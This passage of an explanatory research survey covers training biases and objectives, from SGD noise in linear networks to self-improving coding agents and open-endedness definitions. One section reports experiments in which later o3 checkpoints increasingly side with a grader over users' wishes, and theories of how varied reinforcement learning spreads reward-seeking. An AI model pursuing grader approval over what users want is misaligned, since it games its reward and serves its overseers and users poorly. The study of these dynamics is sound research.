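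With 16 numbers instead of one, the noise in the targets can be stronger in some directions than in others. Let λ be the noise variance in one direction, measured relative to the average. If the first layer stretches that direction by a factor *a*, the second must shrink it by the same factor, and the entropic penalty is proportional to

*a*² + λ/*a*²

The penalty is smallest when *a* is the fourth root of λ. If λ is 4, the best stretch is 1.41, which gives a penalty of 4, compared with 5 for the zero-weight solution. The trained networks followed this rule closely. In deeper networks, the uneven stretching appeared only in the first and last layers, as predicted.

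Weight decay pulls the network towards zero weights, but the network never quite reaches them if the noise is uneven. If the weight decay coefficient equals that of the entropic penalty, the predicted stretch for λ = 4 falls only from 1.41 to 1.31. Arditi and colleagues found a close match to this prediction too. Without weight decay, the step size and batch size cancel out of the prediction and affect only how fast the network drifts.

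So one formula, fixed in advance, predicted the outcome for different noise, depths and amounts of weight decay. This is good evidence for the stable-objective claim in this small setting. It is a less useful guide to performance on new data, because every solution on the curve computes the same function and SGD's bias affects only how the network copies its input.

The preferred solution also depends on how the program stores the weights. When Arditi and colleagues stored each layer's weights as a product of two matrices, the entropic penalty was lowest at the zero-weight solution, regardless of the noise. They trained both versions from matching starting points and measured how much the layers added to the signal relative to the size of the input.

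| Stored weights | Activation | Even noise | Uneven noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix per layer | None | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| One matrix per layer | ReLU | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Product of two matrices | None | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Product of two matrices | ReLU | 0.0028 | 0.0030 |

In all eight cases, the output differed from a perfect copy by less than 1%. The linear versions can represent exactly the same functions, and the same formula accounts for both results. The theory covers only linear networks, so the collapse in the ReLU networks is observed but not derived from the theory.

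The formula was less accurate when both the inputs and the noise varied more in some directions than in others. Arditi and colleagues tested this with two numbers per layer. The prediction worked well if the uneven directions of the inputs lined up with those of the noise. If they were at 45 degrees, the error was larger, and it grew as the variances became more uneven. Smaller steps did not remove the error, although one would expect them to help because the formula is an approximation for small steps. Misaligned noise may cause the error by making the weights circulate, as in Chaudhari and Soatto's theory, but Arditi and colleagues did not determine the cause.

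Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, propose a related function for larger networks. It favours learning fastest in directions where many parameter settings produce similar functions. For ReLU networks, these directions tend to be smooth. The preference grows with training noise and vanishes without it, so theories of noiseless gradient flow would miss it. The work is theoretical and makes a prediction that experiments could test.

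### Whom a trained model follows

Even a function that predicted training perfectly would describe the training process, not the trained network. For example, a network that SGD has pushed towards small weights does not try to keep them small once training stops. A trained network may also pursue an objective that no term in its training loss represents.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from reinforcement learning. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both policies earned the same reward during training, so some bias must have determined which one the agent learned. Moving the coin reveals which it was.

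Language models pose a similar problem. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when a grader, often another program, approves of its answer. The model may learn to do what its users want or whatever the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what users want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on these experiments, explains why it isn't enough to change only what the model believes about the grader. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers Python loops written in a compact form called a list comprehension, and starts using that form. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like the form too. The researchers therefore train the model further on invented documents describing a grader who wants one thing and users or developers who want another, then count how often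 it adopts each side's choice.

This is a pursuit test of the kind Kenton and colleagues recommend, but it changes the model's beliefs about the consequences of its actions rather than the consequences themselves. A model that seeks reward would switch when the grader's supposed preference changed, whereas a model with a fixed habit of writing comprehensions would keep writing them no matter which side the documents said preferred them.

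The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. According to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that took part, the run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. The preferences were invented for the test, so the models could not have been rewarded for these particular choices during the run and had learned something more general than a set of habits.

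This result is better evidence for the pursuit claim than any of the fitted penalties, but it concerns the trained model, not the bias of its training. It also comes from a single run of a single model and has other possible explanations. The model might follow the grader because it treats the grader as the better judge of a correct answer, without pursuing reward for its own sake. The invented documents might also be more persuasive about one party than the other, though this alone would not explain why the tendency grew over the run unless later versions were also more easily persuaded.

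### How training can spread a trait

If a helpful model and a reward-seeking one earn the same reward, something else must explain why reward-seeking models become more common. Van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical account in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They predict that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches a similar hypothesis with a simpler model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if training is diverse enough.

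As a rough illustration, suppose a model can earn reward either through habits that each work in one environment or through a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. The general strategy starts out 1,000 times less likely than the habit that works in any given environment. Training lasts 1,000 rounds. Each round takes place in one environment and multiplies the odds of every strategy that succeeds there by 1.01.

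With one environment, both strategies gain equally, so the general one remains 1,000 times less likely. With two environments, each habit gains from only 500 rounds while the general strategy gains from all 1,000, but the general strategy is still about seven times less likely at the end. With ten environments, it ends up almost eight times more likely than any of the habits. The general strategy never earns more reward than the right habit in a given round. It becomes more likely because what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

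Real training would probably slow the general strategy down at first, because a model can earn reward only for what it tries. If it tries one strategy nine times as often as another, it earns nine times as many rewards for the first, even when both work equally well. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes these "rich-get-richer" dynamics and emphasises how much the result can depend on the traits a model has before reinforcement learning begins. Variety in training and a model's early habits may therefore favour different strategies.

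In these models, the bias that spreads reward-seeking consists of how often the model tries each strategy and how widely each strategy transfers. Neither involves ranking outcomes, so the bias is not itself an objective. Yet the resulting model may have an objective in the strongest sense, changing its behaviour whenever it learns that the grading criteria have changed. Similarly, animals that make plans evolved through mutation and selection, without any planning.

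The results on o3 fit this account but don't test it, because later versions had more training overall, so the effect of variety can't be separated from the effect of amount. A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same amount of computation for each, and then give each copy conflicting beliefs about its grader and its users. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, the copies with the most varied training should favor the grader over the users most often.

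## What self-improving systems select for in practice

Language models can also drive an open-ended search, either by proposing changes to programs or by judging which results are interesting. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) takes the first approach. It starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code, and creates new versions by having agents edit their own code. The DGM tests each change on coding tasks, whereas the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design, would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the search open-ended because it keeps an archive of working agents, including poor ones, and any of them may become the ancestor of a better one.

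### How the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents

In each iteration, the DGM picks a parent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes an improvement. The parent then uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make the change in its own code. The language models stay the same, so only the tools, prompts and workflow around them evolve. A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

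An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where α is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its working children. For example, in an archive of three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 4 | 0.500 × 1/5 = 0.100 | 35% |
| Y | 40% | 1 | 0.269 × 1/2 = 0.134 | 48% |
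| Z | 20% | 0 | 0.047 × 1 = 0.047 | 17% |

If X had no children, its chance would be 73%.

The first factor is an objective, though not a hidden one, because it ranks agents by score and the search uses the ranking to decide which ones to develop. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say a future version could evolve the tasks too, so that self-improvement would no longer be "tied to a single objective". The archive's entry test also ranks agents, but with only two levels.

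The second factor, called a "novelty bonus", falls as an agent produces more working children. It doesn't compare what agents do, so two agents with identical code both get the full bonus if neither has children. An agent whose children all fail also keeps its full bonus. The factor is therefore similar to the temporary rewards in Hazan and colleagues' method, which fall as a state receives more visits.

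Neither factor depends on the content of an edit, which is determined by the language models and their instructions. The instructions call for o1 to suggest one improvement that would help with any code repository. If the models tend to suggest certain kinds of tools, those tools will appear more often in the archive, even though no score measures that tendency.

### Whether the editor or the score drives improvement

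After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which uses real issues from Python projects, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On a subset of Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full Polyglot benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
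|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The public logs of these runs also let us check whether the edits respond to the failures that prompt them. When the DGM shows o1 a failed task, it picks the task at random from the parent's failures, so if the failure guides the edit, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) found no such advantage. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure that o1 had seen, compared with an expected 16.4 if the choice of failure made no difference. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points.

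Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 proposed letting the editing tool change a range of lines in response to each of three different failures. The starting agent's tool could only replace whole files, as stated in its description, so the repetition may reflect the starting point as much as any bias in o1.

An edit that helped equally with every failure would show no advantage in this test, and the prompt asks for general improvements. The models were also much weaker than current ones. In separate experiments by He, the small model Qwen3-4B repaired a failure 20 percentage points more often when given that failure than when given a similar one. Feedback can therefore direct edits, even if it did not detectably do so in the DGM.

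Selection by score might be enough to explain the DGM's progress. A simulation by He replaced the DGM's edits with random ones that made agents neither better nor worse on average, and its median best score was 51%, against 50% in the real run. The simulation gave 44% for the version with a fixed editor, against a real score of 39%, and 24% for the version without an archive, against 23%. The size of the random changes came from the real runs, so the simulation doesn't rule out that the real edits helped.

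Variation between runs weakens the evidence that self-editing matters on SWE-bench. In 90% of simulated runs, the best score fell between 37% and 65% for the full Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and between 31% and 59% with a fixed editor, so an 11-point gap between two single runs could easily be luck. The evidence from Polyglot is stronger, because three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

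The language model is still essential, since random edits would rarely leave a program working. On SWE-bench, 51% of the full DGM's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the edits.

The search selects for success with a particular language model on a particular benchmark, and the gains do not always carry over. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini solving the tasks, improved on the starting agent by only 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues interpret both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, which is hard to accept for the second.

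### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems change different parts of the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, a different objective from the DGM's. An agent with a poor score but excellent descendants would rank highly, whereas the DGM's formula lowers a parent's chance of selection with each working child, however good the child is. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) changes the information behind each edit by comparing several agents' attempts at the same task, which alters the bias in what the search proposes.

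*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that proposes edits, which was fixed in the DGM. Some agents added a persistent memory and a record of past performance. When the researchers moved evolved agents to a new task, grading answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes edits rather than the part that does tasks.

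In the main experiments, the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stayed fixed, and the score measured only performance on tasks. A better editing procedure therefore doesn't raise an agent's own score, but it can spread if it gives the agent better descendants. Evolvability seems to spread in a similar way under novelty search. In both cases, an explicit objective shapes a bias that it doesn't measure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that their results come from fixed benchmarks and don't show that improvement can continue without limit.

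### A language model that judges what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to help decide which tasks a game-playing agent should practise. An earlier method favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate had recently changed, but it could waste time on trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI prompts the language model with a list of tasks the agent already does well to identify which others are interesting, then multiplies the sampling weight of each task labelled boring by 0.001.

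In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 repetitive tasks and 1,023 impossible ones. If the agent were progressing equally fast on all 105 learnable tasks, the older method would spend 14% of its practice on the interesting ones. With a judge that labelled every task correctly, the figure would be over 99%. In the experiment, agents learned 4 tasks when they sampled all tasks equally, 55 with the older method, and 82 with the judge. Replacing the judge's labels with the researchers' own made almost no difference.

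The judge, a version of GPT-3 in this experiment, learned its notion of interestingness from human text. In a model that only suggests tasks, that notion biases the suggestions. OMNI turns it into an objective, because the search ranks interesting tasks above boring ones and uses the ranking to choose what to practise. The ranking could also meet the stable-objective claim, since a frozen model with a fixed prompt can judge new tasks in advance. But its judgments depend on what the agent has already learned, much as the novelty score depends on the archive.

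Zhang, Lehman and colleagues argue for a judge partly because systems that optimise a hand-written measure of interestingness tend to exploit its flaws. But a judge's verdict is also a measure, so systems could exploit its flaws too. The fixed list of tasks in Crafter left little room for this.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removes the fixed list of tasks. Language models invent each task and write the code for its simulated world and reward. The preference for interesting tasks enters at two points. The prompt includes an instruction to propose an interesting new task, which biases the proposals. A check then compares each proposed task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting enough, which is an explicit ranking.

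In one illustrated run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second check discarded only 1. The proposals therefore had much more influence than the ranking, at least in that run. Faldor and colleagues report that the system produced less varied tasks without the judge, but their comparison removed both the request in the prompt and the second check. Removing only the check would show how much the explicit ranking contributes.

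They also measured progress by counting solved tasks that a language model rated as interesting. This measure favors a search that uses such a model to choose its tasks. The measure of variety is more independent, because it counts how many regions of a map of task descriptions and code the search reaches.

### How well a judge matches mathematicians

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested how well an AI judge predicted choices that mathematicians had made for their own purposes. The theorems came from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Its contributors mark some theorems as main results, include some in curated lists and refer to some by name. The study also tested how well these choices were predicted by a weighted sum of computable features, such as the length of a theorem's proof and the number of subfields it draws on.

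The table gives the probability that each method ranks a chosen theorem above an unchosen one from the same subfield. Chance is 0.5.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Judge, seeing only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features of the statement and proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
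| Features and judge combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

When the judge also saw the proofs, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to the judge's knowledge of the results that people teach and survey. A search guided by this judge might therefore favour results that resemble those already in textbooks.

The mathematicians' choices fit the stable-objective claim fairly well, if loosely. A single set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the features' above-chance predictive power across all three kinds of choice. Weights fitted to Mathlib also predicted which theorems in a different library appeared on a well-known list of 100 theorems, almost as well as weights fitted to that library itself.

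The judge was much weaker on two decisions that an open-ended search has to make. It picked the real theorem from close variants 45% of the time, compared with 26% by chance. It scored only 0.549 on definitions. Mathematicians seem to value definitions for their later use, which nobody can observe when a definition is new. OMNI-EPIC's second check also compares close variants, though in a different field.

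### Definitions of open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended if it is both novel and learnable to an observer. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products. The system is novel if, for every *t* and *T*, some later product has a larger expected error than ℓ(*t*, *T*). It is learnable if seeing more products always lowers the expected error for any given future product.

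For instance, after seeing ten products, the observer might predict the eleventh with an error of 2 and the twentieth with an error of 3, which fits novelty. If the error for the twentieth falls to 2.5 after fifteen products, that fits learnability. A television showing random noise fails on novelty because the observer soon learns all there is to know about the noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails on learnability because earlier channels don't help predict later ones.

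What counts as interesting depends on the function that measures the observer's errors. A research student predicting a laboratory's next paper would care about errors in predicting its methods, but not its font. If the observer only watches, the function measures the system without influencing it. But Hughes and colleagues also describe a "proxy observer", whose feedback improves the system, and mention language models as a way to build one. The function then guides the search and becomes an objective. They leave open whether a system could optimise open-endedness directly.

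A system can meet this definition and still have a fixed objective. AlphaGo, one of the main examples given for the definition, was trained to win at Go. In *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended AI, Sheth and colleagues adopt the same definition but write that open-ended systems do not optimise a fixed, explicit objective. That is wrong for AlphaGo and for the DGM, which they cite as an application of open-ended methods. They also warn that designers can build in values that make the process systematically favour undesired outcomes. Either a score or a bias could have this effect.

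In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that a system can keep producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. Their definition concerns environments where an agent repeatedly acts and receives a reward. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach that level on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

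An agent with eight possible actions never needs more than three bits to specify the best one, so its environment is not open-ended. Their example of an open-ended environment amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch, when on, adds a hidden amount to the reward, and that amount is drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. An agent that knows nothing about the switches should leave them all off. About 16% of switches have positive values, so an agent that learned a switch's value and turned it on only if the value was positive would gain 0.083 per switch on average. It can keep raising its reward only by learning about more switches.

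The bit-equivalent is an external measure, because the agent pursues reward rather than information. But the definition depends on a reward function, so open-endedness in this sense requires an objective. Zhu and Van Roy also prove that an agent succeeds if it starts by considering only the first few switches and adds more on a suitable schedule. The designer has to supply this schedule, which is a bias in the agent's search because it sets the order in which the agent learns about the switches without ranking their rewards.

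### Testing the biases that remain

An observer can find the explicit rankings in these systems by reading the code, but can't tell from it whether a language model's habits also act as objectives. A useful experiment would run the DGM with the same archive, editor and preference for parents with few children, but ignore scores when choosing parents. This would serve the same purpose as the random scores in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment. If line-by-line editing tools spread through the archive just as quickly, selection by score would not be needed to explain their spread.

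None of the published comparisons isolates the score in this way. The version without an archive comes closest, because every working child replaces its parent whatever its score. Its best score on SWE-bench rose only from 20% to 23.3%, which suggests that the editor's habits produce little improvement without selection. But that version also can't return to an earlier agent after a bad edit, which could also explain the small gain.

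Another experiment could test a habit that makes no difference to the score, such as keeping a log of past edits. The researchers would subtract a small amount from the score of every agent with a log and let the search produce many more children. If the editor merely proposes logs often, agents without them should eventually win, as B did in the two-outcome search. If logs persisted, the researchers could test the pursuit claim by blocking the usual way of adding one and checking whether the editor finds another way. Polyglot would be the practical benchmark to use, since testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5 there and $350 on SWE-bench.
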